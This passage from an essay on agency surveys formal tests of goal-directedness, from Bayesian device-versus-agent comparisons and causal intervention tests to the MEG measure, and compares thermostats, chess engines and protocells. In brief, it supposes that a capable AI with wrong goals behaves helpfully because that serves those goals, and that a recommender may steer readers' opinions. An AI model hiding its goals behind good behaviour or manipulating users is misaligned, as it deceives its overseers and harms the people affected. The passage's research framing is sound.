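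The result depends heavily on the priors. One principled choice is to write every description as a computer program and give a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which favours shorter descriptions. But a device program can itself contain a planner, so "Find the shortest route to square 17" can be a device description. It is longer than the corresponding agent description only by the length of the planner, so the agent description's advantage can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so almost everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) for goals. This may work, but it is an adjustment made to get sensible answers and doesn't follow from the idea of agency.

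Their trials used a simpler set of descriptions. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent's goal is to reach a particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that one kind of description gave to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a better fit.

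| Path | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes its target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

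The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1. The inefficient trip to the blue balloon still counts as agency because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple devices would get there. For the path that changes target, Orseau and colleagues had to use agents that sometimes switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description would have scored better.

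These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but the experimenters chose the paths and did not compare the results with human judgements. Two of the verdicts also depend on what the observer left out. The wall-follower could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four. For the random path, giving each move a probability of one quarter would score about 138.6, better than either description, so the 92 per cent means only that the device description did less badly than the other one.

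### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the Bayesian test considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to stop it. The paper adds that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single yes-or-no choice, naming its goal cannot be shorter than naming its behaviour. The illustrative calculation with two situations has the same problem.

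One proposed criterion defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe does not meet this criterion, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go (X) only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 otherwise. The causal diagram has a second row for the rules that govern these variables:

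```
   +-----------------------------+
   |                             |
   v                             |
 rule D  <----  rule X         rule U
   |              |              |
   v              v              v
   D   ------->   X   ------->   U
```

Rule D is the mouse's way of choosing, rule X is how slippery the ice is, and rule U is how often the cheese is on each side. The bottom row shows ordinary causation, in which choosing leads to moving and moving leads to cheese. The two arrows that end at rule D are the sign of an agent, because they mean that the way the mouse chooses depends on what will happen after it has chosen. The following probabilities of getting the cheese, calculated from the example, show why it should:

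| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | If the mouse chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An experimenter can discover the arrows as follows:

1. She changes where the cheese usually is, keeps everything else the same, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. If the mouse starts choosing differently, she draws an arrow from rule U to rule D.
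2. She does the same with the ice. If the mouse responds, she draws an arrow from rule X to rule D.
3. She arranges things so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. If it now stops responding to changes in the cheese, it had been responding because of what its choice would bring about. D is therefore a decision.
4. She arranges things so that the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. Its response to the cheese has no such explanation, so U is what the mouse values for its own sake.

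The procedure can reveal goals that nobody intended. Designers of a system that recommends articles might worry that it will push readers towards extreme opinions, because people who hold them click more predictably. They could try to prevent this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of each reader, instead of for real clicks. But if the model learned from earlier readers' reactions, a change in how recommendations affect opinions will also change its predictions, and therefore the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may still be influencing its readers in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis of a diagram without the upper row had found no incentive to do so.

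They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best choice available, which real mice don't do. Another is that only agents' decision rules respond to later consequences in the way that steps 3 and 4 detect. This second assumption is very close to the definition of an agent, so the proof shows that the procedure finds whatever fits the definition, but doesn't show that the definition is a good account of agency. The procedure also makes mistakes when other assumptions fail. For example, if a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, it treats them as a single agent.

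The verdict can also depend on whether the experimenter includes the process that created the system. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, and its developers usually fix the policy afterwards. If someone then changes the effects of the program's actions, it keeps following the same policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. A system that can learn about the change and adapt without retraining would count as an agent on its own, as would a person who goes to a shop's new address after hearing that it has moved.

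### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

If we know how a system works inside, we can also ask whether its internal states make sense as beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set out what this would require. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the chooser sees only signals that depend on the state of the world, not the state itself. Each action affects the next state and earns a reward. The chooser has to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

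Their systems are machines whose internal state m determines the output and changes with each input. An interpretation assigns to every m a belief ψ(m), which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the world. The machine counts as solving the problem if it meets two conditions:

- When an input arrives, the machine moves to a state whose assigned belief is exactly the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief, the action and the input.
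- In every state, its output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state, or output(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the optimal policy.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The world has two hidden states, and the machine's own state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its probability that the world is in state 1. It outputs action 1 when this number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is certain the world is in state 2. It takes action 1, after which the world is equally likely to be in either state. Signal 1 has a probability of 1/5 if the world is now in state 1 and 3/5 if it is in state 2. If that signal arrives, Bayes' rule gives

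(½ × 1/5) / (½ × 1/5 + ½ × 3/5) = 1/4

and the machine's mechanical rule does move it from 0 to 0.25. It then takes action 2. Someone who knew only the rule would see a number changing according to a formula, but the formula carries out correct reasoning about Sondik's problem.

Biehl and Virgo require only that the interpretation be consistent, and consistency depends on the machine alone. Unlike Dennett, they don't require the interpretation to improve anyone's predictions, so a machine can qualify even if an observer who knows its workings can already predict it perfectly without mentioning beliefs. The beliefs can also be completely false. Sondik's machine would still qualify if its signals came from a random number generator, because it would still reason correctly about the world it assumes, even though that world doesn't exist.

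Biehl and Virgo call the pair of machine and decision problem an agent, so one machine that solves two problems belongs to two agents. Their definition requires exact use of Bayes' rule and optimal choices, so probably no animal meets it. They accept this, and say they made these assumptions to get a precise example of a definition, not because the assumptions are realistic.

### Why many interpretations fit the same behaviour

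McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to outward behaviour and consider every belief and goal that could fit it. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond, perhaps with some randomness, to any sequence of inputs. The observer then looks for an imaginary environment, and an event that counts as success, for which no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once. They call this combination a teleo-environment, and it represents the beliefs and goals attributed to the system.

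Every system has at least one such interpretation. For example, if success never happens whatever the system does, then every way of behaving is equally good. One might hope to exclude such cases by requiring the goal to determine the behaviour, so that nothing else would do as well. McGregor and colleagues prove in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), that this requirement excludes only systems that behave randomly. The argument has two parts:

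- A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, so are its ingredients, and the goal does not determine which of them the system follows.
- For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which the system loses all hope of success as soon as it departs from that policy. The policy is then the only optimal one.

A stone that does nothing is therefore a perfectly rational agent that believes doing anything else will lead to disaster. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and give the 2018 Bayesian test as an example of such an attempt.

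The theorem does not refute that test, because Orseau and colleagues weigh each goal by its prior rather than counting a system as an agent whenever some goal fits it. A goal that amounts to a list of everything the stone does would have a very small prior. But the theorem does show that the test depends entirely on the priors to separate agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework has no equivalent of these priors and cannot identify which interpretations are natural or productive. This is a serious omission from a formal version of Dennett's idea, because he thought the stance much more productive for some systems than for others.

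The same action can also fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A brings a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell which environment it is in. If it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B, which raises its chance of at least one success from 90 per cent to 100 per cent. An observer could say that the system thinks it is probably in X but doesn't care about a second success, or that it is convinced it is in Y. Both interpretations predict the same action, and McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always keep either kind of interpretation up to date as new inputs arrive.

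They suspect that limits on reasoning will help to identify the better interpretations. For example, a driver may have to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but be unable to remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off he takes the wrong exit, and if he never turns off he misses both, so his best plan is to toss a coin at each exit. For a driver without memory, random behaviour can thus be the uniquely best way to pursue a goal, which the theorem rules out for systems without such limits. Limits change which behaviour a goal can explain, but nobody has yet used this to rank interpretations.

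### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

If nearly anything can count as an agent under some description, it may be better to measure how well a particular goal explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define such a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They first choose a utility function U and work out how systems with varying degrees of competence would pursue it. For a single choice, the probability of action d in situation s is

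π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where the sum covers all the available actions d′. When β is 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Each of these policies is the most random one that achieves its level of expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond the goal. The measure takes the β that best predicts the real behaviour and compares its predictions with guessing. With n possible actions,

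MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise, the best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

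MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top, and a wind that sometimes blew the agent an extra square upwards. The agent's score for the true goal fell as its moves became more random, from 2.4 when a tenth were random to 0.20 when half were, and to almost nothing beyond that. The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal. The best policy scored 37.8 with a goal of one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four, which broadly supports their view that success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal.

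When the researchers searched for the best-fitting goal instead of specifying one, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the official one did. However, the search scored only 34.3 in the one-square task, where the true goal scores 37.8, so it evidently missed a better explanation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

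The trivial interpretations from the no-go theorem are a problem here too. If we let a system's own actions be its goal, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the investigator choose which outcomes the goal may concern and leave the actions out, so the score depends on the investigator's choice of variables. The rock can also get a perfect score if we treat the rock's size as a decision and blocking the pipe as the goal, and no other size would block it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

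Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as a determined search. The measure gives a score of 0 for any goal that the system cannot affect, so it avoids calling the wandering mouse goal-directed, but it also gives 0 to a hungry mouse that searches every corner. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

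Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. These goals predict the same path until someone offers it bread, and they can be divided further in endlessly many ways. Adding a second mouse makes the goals harder to identify, since each animal's best move may depend on what the other is likely to do. Methods that take this into account soon require too much computation to be practical. They conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

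Other researchers look for goals inside the system. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to predict from a network's internal activity whether it had learned from sparse or frequent rewards, assuming that sparse rewards produce more goal-directed systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to combine internal and behavioural evidence. A capable system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully because that serves its goals, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable.

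Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that, after disturbances, it still returns to an attractor, a state or pattern in which it tends to settle. This definition requires no utility function, but it would also count a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) notes that restricting the definition to far-from-equilibrium systems would also exclude the moving patterns in Lenia, a simulated world with no explicit energy, even though they meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. The paper leaves open whether the shape of the set of states from which a system returns to its attractor could provide a general measure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as still to come.

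### What the tests leave out

These tests don't show where a system's goal came from or whether missing it would harm the system. Suppose an engineer builds a robot mouse that moves exactly as a real one does but drops the cheese in a bin instead of eating it. Both mice get the same score for reaching cheese, but only the real one will starve without it. The rewards in Biehl and Virgo's definition exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

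MacDermott and colleagues' measure excludes stakes for a mathematical reason as well. Multiplying a utility function by a million leaves the score unchanged, because the best-fitting β becomes a million times smaller. This is sensible because the units of utility are arbitrary, but it means the score reflects how closely behaviour follows a goal, not how much reaching it matters to the system.

These omissions are deliberate. McGregor and colleagues say they want to explain in what sense a system behaves like an agent, whatever else a "true" agent may need. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the work of Kenton and colleagues, and requires that a system be able to direct its actions towards a given objective, no matter who gave it. *A Matter of Time*, by contrast, argues that goal-directedness should not be reduced to a target that a designer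 assigns. It takes the minimal biological form of goal-directedness to be an organism's tendency to preserve the conditions for its own continuation.

The causal test comes closest to what enactivists want. The blind protocell swims towards food whatever its own condition, so if the food turned to poison, it would swim to its death. It would therefore fail the test unless we included the evolution of its sensors. A cell with metabolism-based chemotaxis might pass, because it keeps swimming in the same direction only while doing so keeps it healthy. But if it did, so would a robot that learned to avoid a chemical because its designer had started to penalise it for going near.

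## Why do thermostats and chess engines divide the two camps?

A robot mouse can score as highly for pursuing cheese as a real mouse that will starve without it. Thermostats and chess engines are existing devices that raise the same problem. Neither is an agent under the self-maintenance criterion. Under the goal-pursuit criterion, a chess engine is one of the clearest examples of an agent, while researchers disagree about the thermostat.

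The thermostat considered here has a fixed rule and the chess engine has a fixed program, so the engine does not learn between games.

Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss either device in their 2009 paper, so the table below applies their definition to reach verdicts on their conditions. Among defenders of goal-pursuit tests, Dennett uses both devices as examples in *True Believers* (1981). Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), agrees with much of Dennett's view but excludes thermostats. His "unity condition" allows us to explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only if those wants and thoughts bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that a test's own author gives.

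| Condition or test | Thermostat | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No. The manufacturer decides which parts belong to it. | No. Playing chess neither produces nor repairs any part of it. |
| Precariousness | No. It still works after ten years in a drawer. | No. A copy on a disk lasts just as well if nobody runs it. |
| Interactional asymmetry | Arguably. Its switch controls whether heat enters the room. | Arguably. Its moves limit what the opponent can do, but the opponent's moves limit it too. |
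| Self-produced norms | No. Whoever turns the dial sets the standard. | No. A programmer decided that winning counts as success. |
| Intentional stance | Barely (stated). Treating it as wanting a warm room works, but so does knowing its design. | Yes (stated). Assuming that it wants to win is often the only practical way to predict it. |
| Unity condition | No (stated). One rule covers everything it does. | Yes. Its good moves have little in common except that they help it to win. |
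| Device or agent | Borderline (stated). Its rule and its goal are about equally short. | Yes. Its goal is far shorter than a list of its replies. |
| Causal test | No, unless we include its designers (stated). It would keep its rule if the heater began to cool the room. | Unclear. It plays by new rules only if someone enters them. |
| Functional agency | No (stated). It has no model of what its actions do. | Yes, if someone keeps its model of the game up to date. |
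| Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule | Yes, in a simple model. Its state can represent certainty that the room is too cold or too warm. | Only if it plays perfectly, because the test requires the best action every time. |
| Goal-directedness score | At most 0.69 per choice, because it has two options. | Up to 3.40 per move, if it has 30 legal moves. |

### What both devices lack

A thermostat's sensor and switch stay in working order whether or not they are controlling anything. A chess engine needs electricity, but its moves don't affect the supply. Neither device contains processes that need one another to continue, so neither is an individual under the 2009 definition.

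A thermostat can protect itself by accident. If it keeps a house warm enough to stop the pipes from bursting, it may save its own wiring from a flood. It would then meet the clause that requires a system's interventions to help maintain it, but it would still fail the definition as a whole, because that clause applies only to systems whose processes already sustain one another.

The example closest to a thermostat in the 2009 paper is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed. Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as the standard example of coupling and contrast it with an animal moving through space, but they do not say whether it is an agent. Their view of chess engines is easier to infer, since they say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

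Supporters of the self-maintenance criterion would think self-maintenance matters because it gives a system its own standard for what counts as a mistake. If a programmer swapped a chess engine's scores for a win and a loss, the engine would play to lose with the same skill, and nothing in its organisation would make this a mistake. A mutant bacterium that swims away from sugar does make a mistake by this standard, because it starves.

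### Why the thermostat splits the goal-pursuit camp

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. He excludes a lectern, however, because the intentional stance gives us no new predictions about it. We could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay there and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

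Someone who knows nothing about a thermostat's mechanism can predict its behavior by treating it as wanting a warm room. An engineer can make the same predictions by assuming that the device will do what its designers intended, which Dennett calls the design stance. He calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case and jokes about granting it half a dozen beliefs.

The beliefs Dennett attributes to a thermostat are hardly about temperature, since the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it had a different sensor and a valve in place of the boiler. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to give the mechanism another job without reorganising it, and he thinks that at some point it really has beliefs about heat and about the room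 it is in. He therefore treats the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree, although none of his additions would make a cold room bad for the thermostat.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent. A simple count, which is not theirs, shows why. Suppose that the thermostat registers only "too cold" or "too warm" and can only turn the heater on or off. It could then follow any of four rules, and each one matches a goal:

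- Heat only when the room is too cold: keep it near the set temperature.
- Always heat: make it as warm as possible.
- Never heat: let it get as cold as possible.
- Heat only when the room is too warm: keep it away from the set temperature.

If the four rules are equally likely beforehand, and so are the four goals, the thermostat's behaviour supports both descriptions equally, so the probability that it is an agent stays at one half however long anyone watches it.

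Kenton and colleagues reach a split verdict for a different reason. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so it fails their test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Enactivists could agree, since they also trace the thermostat's goal to its makers.

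Bennett excludes the thermostat because a single link between temperature and switch explains all its actions. An animal that hunts, digs and steals for food is different because no single stimulus or movement is common to all these episodes. He stresses that the distinction does not depend on whether the system is an animal or an artefact.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* also excludes the thermostat. To have functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper compares the thermostat with a self-driving car, which models how steering and braking affect its position and speed. A thermostat has no such model, because its designers' knowledge of heating is only implicit in its rule.

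### How well does the chess engine do?

Anyone who plays against a chess computer has a reason to treat it as an agent. In Dennett's example, the computer won't take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose its rook. He estimates that perhaps six of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering. If there are 30 legal moves and the computer always plays one of the best six, an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can give its actual move five times the probability that a blind guess would. Over a game of 40 moves, the opponent can give the whole sequence 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, times the probability that blind guessing would.

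This kind of description can be useful even for a system that does not search ahead. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can play well by responding directly to the position on the board, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

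Such a network does worse on the causal test, because it would go on making the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss AlphaGo, but their verdict on policies fixed after training would apply to it. So two leading versions of the goal-pursuit criterion give different results for a very skilful player as well as for thermostats.

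An engine that searches is harder to classify. Suppose it reads the rules of chess from a file, and someone edits the file so that stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win for the player who forces it. The engine will start playing for stalemate. It passes the causal test if the edit only gives it new information about the rules, but fails if the edit turns it into a different engine. A person also has to learn of a new rule before she can play by it, so the engine's need for new information does not by itself count against it. But she can hear about the rule in conversation or work it out after a few surprising results, while the engine relies on someone who knows which file to edit.

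The engine's adaptation to its opponent does not settle the matter either. It responds to each move, but it would give the same reply in the same position to a beginner and to a world champion, because it follows a fixed policy that covers a great many positions.

### Jonas's torpedo

The objection that a machine's purpose belongs to somebody else is almost as old as cybernetics. Hans Jonas raised it in the early 1950s, and Sachs, in *Naturalized Teleology*, reconstructs his argument in terms of a torpedo:

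1. A human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is hers, and the torpedo is her instrument.
2. Engineers replace the pilot with a regulator that connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder. The regulator is one more mechanical part, and it can't resist its own decay any better than the other parts can.
3. The purpose does not suddenly pass to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo is still an instrument for someone else's purpose.

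The same argument applies to a thermostat that replaces a caretaker who used to light the boiler on cold mornings. Jonas concluded that feedback may be necessary for purpose but is not sufficient. Animals act because they need something or something concerns them, and he thought no arrangement of signals and corrections could explain this.

The final step of Jonas's argument assumes much of what he wants to prove. The torpedo's behaviour is purposeful by the cybernetic definition, because the torpedo heads for the ship in the same way with or without the pilot. Jonas can deny that it has a purpose only by requiring purposes to belong to something with needs. A cyberneticist has no reason to accept that requirement unless she already finds the cybernetic definition too weak.

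The pilot and the bacterium differ from the torpedo because they have something to lose. The pilot may drown or face a court martial, and the bacterium may starve. The torpedo destroys itself if it succeeds, which makes it an especially poor example of a system that acts for its own sake. The source of the goal matters less, since the pilot may also be pursuing a target the navy chose, and natural selection shaped the bacterium's tendency to swim towards sugar.

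Jonas believed that we recognise purpose in other organisms only because we are alive ourselves, and that physics could never reveal it. Sachs accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics but rejects this conclusion. He points to what Moreno, Matteo Mossio and other theoretical biologists describe as the loop by which an organism keeps rebuilding itself. A thermostat's loop runs from the temperature to the switch and back, without rebuilding any part of the thermostat. If Sachs is right, the need that Jonas found missing from machines is a matter of organisation, and biologists can study it without relying on their own experience of being alive.

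### Studying systems as if they were agents

McGregor and colleagues concede to critics such as Jonas and the philosopher Fred Dretske that thermostats may lack some important property. They still think a theory of agency should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent. In their "as-if" approach, a researcher compares what a system does with what it should do according to a theory of rational choice.

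Comparing systems with an ideal chooser is a sensible way to do research, because nobody has to decide in advance which systems are real agents. Simple devices also make good test cases, because we know exactly how they work. A mathematical account of goals that fails for a thermostat is unlikely to work for a mouse.

But the approach gives up the goal-pursuit criterion's boldest claim, that a system is an agent *because* the description fits. A theory of systems that behave as if they were agents may also apply to real agents, but it doesn't make the as-if agents real. Jonas could accept every theorem about as-if agents and still deny that thermostats have purposes.

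### Systems that maintain themselves by simple rules

Unlike thermostats and chess engines, some systems have a stronger claim to self-maintenance than to goal pursuit. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even very simple protocells can be clear examples of agency. One such protocell pumps out ions whenever their concentration inside rises above a certain level. Its pump and its metabolism sustain each other, so it has a good claim to meet the self-maintenance criterion.

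The protocell's behaviour, however, is as simple as a thermostat's. One rule covers everything the pump does, so the protocell fails Bennett's unity condition. The rule is about as short as the goal of keeping the concentration low, which puts the protocell on the same borderline between device and agent as the thermostat. If someone reversed the pump's effect, the protocell would keep pumping while the concentration climbed, so it would fail the causal test unless we included its evolution or manufacture. An observer with only a record of each system's readings and responses might be unable to tell which was regulating ions and which was regulating heat. For this reason, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is a much weaker basis for attributing agency than a system's organisation.

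A rigid reflex is a less certain case. Bennett imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects traces of a certain chemical in the water. He thinks this behaviour "plainly invites explanation" by stimulus and response, without wants or thoughts. Yet the reflex feeds the animal, and so helps maintain the processes that make it up. It appears to meet the 2009 definition as written, although Barandiaran and colleagues reserved judgement on reflexes. The case for calling the behaviour action would be stronger if the reflex weakened when the animal was full.

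McGregor and colleagues show that some goal will fit any system, so we can say that the protocell wants fewer ions or that the sea animal wants food. In these two cases, though, the goal adds little to a prediction we could make from the rule alone. Enactivists would answer that the protocell has a goal regardless, because it needs to keep its concentrations within limits. By a "goal" they mean something the system needs, whereas Dennett, like Orseau and colleagues, means whatever best predicts its behaviour. A system can have a goal in the first sense but not the second. For example, a houseplant in a dark cupboard needs light even if nothing it does is directed at getting any.

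### Competence and ownership

The two criteria therefore respond to different properties. Competence is a system's ability to reach a goal reliably and in varied circumstances. Ownership is the relation between a system and a goal when the system's own organisation makes it matter whether it reaches the goal. The examples can be arranged by both:

| | The system owns the goal | The system does not own the goal |
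|---|---|---|
| High competence | A person getting a toothache treated | A chess engine playing to win |
| Low competence | A protocell pumping out ions | A thermostat heating a room |

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* draws a similar distinction, between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends. A system with functional agency can find its own way to a specified goal but need not generate the goal itself. Generating the goal is a stronger condition, which the paper associates with Barandiaran and colleagues. Even then, a system could generate a goal without owning it. A chess program that picked a new aim at random, such as promoting as many pawns as possible, would produce its own goal but lose nothing by failing to achieve it.

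Competence and ownership are not fully independent. A chess engine has competence without ownership. A self-maintaining system has ownership, but if it can do nothing about its needs, it soon stops existing unless it gets help. A kitten that gets its warmth from its mother has such help, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not count it as an agent in that interaction. Their test therefore requires some competence as well as ownership, but so little that a protocell can pass.

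### Is the disagreement only about a word?

If one camp uses "agent" for competent systems and the other for systems with needs of their own, they may not disagree. Without the word, both sides could agree that a chess engine is very good at winning and that losing does it no harm. Some of them already come close to accepting this. Barandiaran and colleagues do not expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the term, and prefer to call it a definition of *minimal* agency. McGregor and colleagues take no position on what a "true" agent needs. The dispute between these two groups over the thermostat is largely about how to use the word.

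Jonas and Dennett disagree about more than the word "agent". Dennett holds that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. On this view, a chess engine's desire to win is simpler than a grandmaster's, but it needs no further ingredient to be real. Jonas holds that without need there is no purpose at all, however skilful the behaviour. If they stopped using the word "agent", they would still disagree about "want" and "purpose", because they differ over whether there can be a goal without someone or something that needs it met. The distinction between competence and ownership does not answer that question.

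The dispute also raises the factual question of whether a system must have something at stake to be competent, which no definition of agency can settle. An enactivist might claim that only such a system can cope flexibly with a changing world. Chess engines are a counterexample to the simplest version of this claim, since they handle positions nobody has seen before and have nothing at stake. But chess has only 64 squares and rules that people fixed in advance, so a narrower version might still hold. To defend one, an enactivist would have to name a task that systems without needs cannot learn and explain why needs would help.

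## Could a machine meet the self-maintenance criterion?

Thermostats and chess engines fail the self-maintenance criterion largely because people design them to be durable and to serve someone else's purposes. A machine with a different design might pass, since the 2009 definition does not require an agent to be alive. The answer depends on what the machine would have to sustain and whether it would also have to make its own parts.

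### A Turing machine with a closed loop

Evan Thompson calls the nervous system autonomous because its organisation is circular and it determines what counts as a stimulus. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a very simple computer can have both features. Their example is a physical version of the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A head reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a control unit follows fixed rules for what the head writes and where it moves next.

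Their argument for circular organisation starts with a thermostat:

1. If the sensor is in one house and the heater in another, the sensor affects the heater but the heater never affects the sensor. The system is open, with an input at one end and an output at the other.
2. If both are in the same house, the air carries the heater's effect back to the sensor. The air now does the same job as the wire, so the loop has no beginning or end unless an observer chooses one.
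3. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The tape corresponds to the paper, so it belongs to the machine's environment.
4. A machine that read one tape and wrote on another would be open. An ordinary Turing machine reads the tape it writes on, so it is closed in the same way as the thermostat in one house.

For self-determination, they use Maturana's principle that a system's own structure determines how it responds to anything. A 0 on the tape may lead one machine to write a 1 and another to leave the 0 alone. Even the "instructions" on the tape of a general-purpose machine have no effect on a machine that isn't built to follow them.

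The argument succeeds against Thompson's description, but a thermostat passes the same test. Enactivists reply, as they do about cellular automata, that closure alone is too weak. The closure in this example is also weaker than the kind Di Paolo and Thompson look for, in which interfering with one process makes another stop. Wiping the tape changes what the head does next but doesn't stop it from working.

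### A machine that finds its own fuel

Villalobos and Dewhurst add precariousness by imagining a mobile Turing machine that runs on chemical fuel and computes where to find more. Its computing and its fuel supply therefore depend on each other. They claim only that this would be "at least some degree" of precariousness or something close to it, and they leave norms, purposes and individuality aside.

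A robot vacuum cleaner that drives itself back to its charging dock has a loop of this kind. The battery powers the computing, the computing steers the wheels, and the wheels take the robot to the dock. Each process eventually stops without the others. Read literally, the 2009 definition might count the robot as an agent when it docks, because it requires processes that depend on one another but doesn't require them to build anything.

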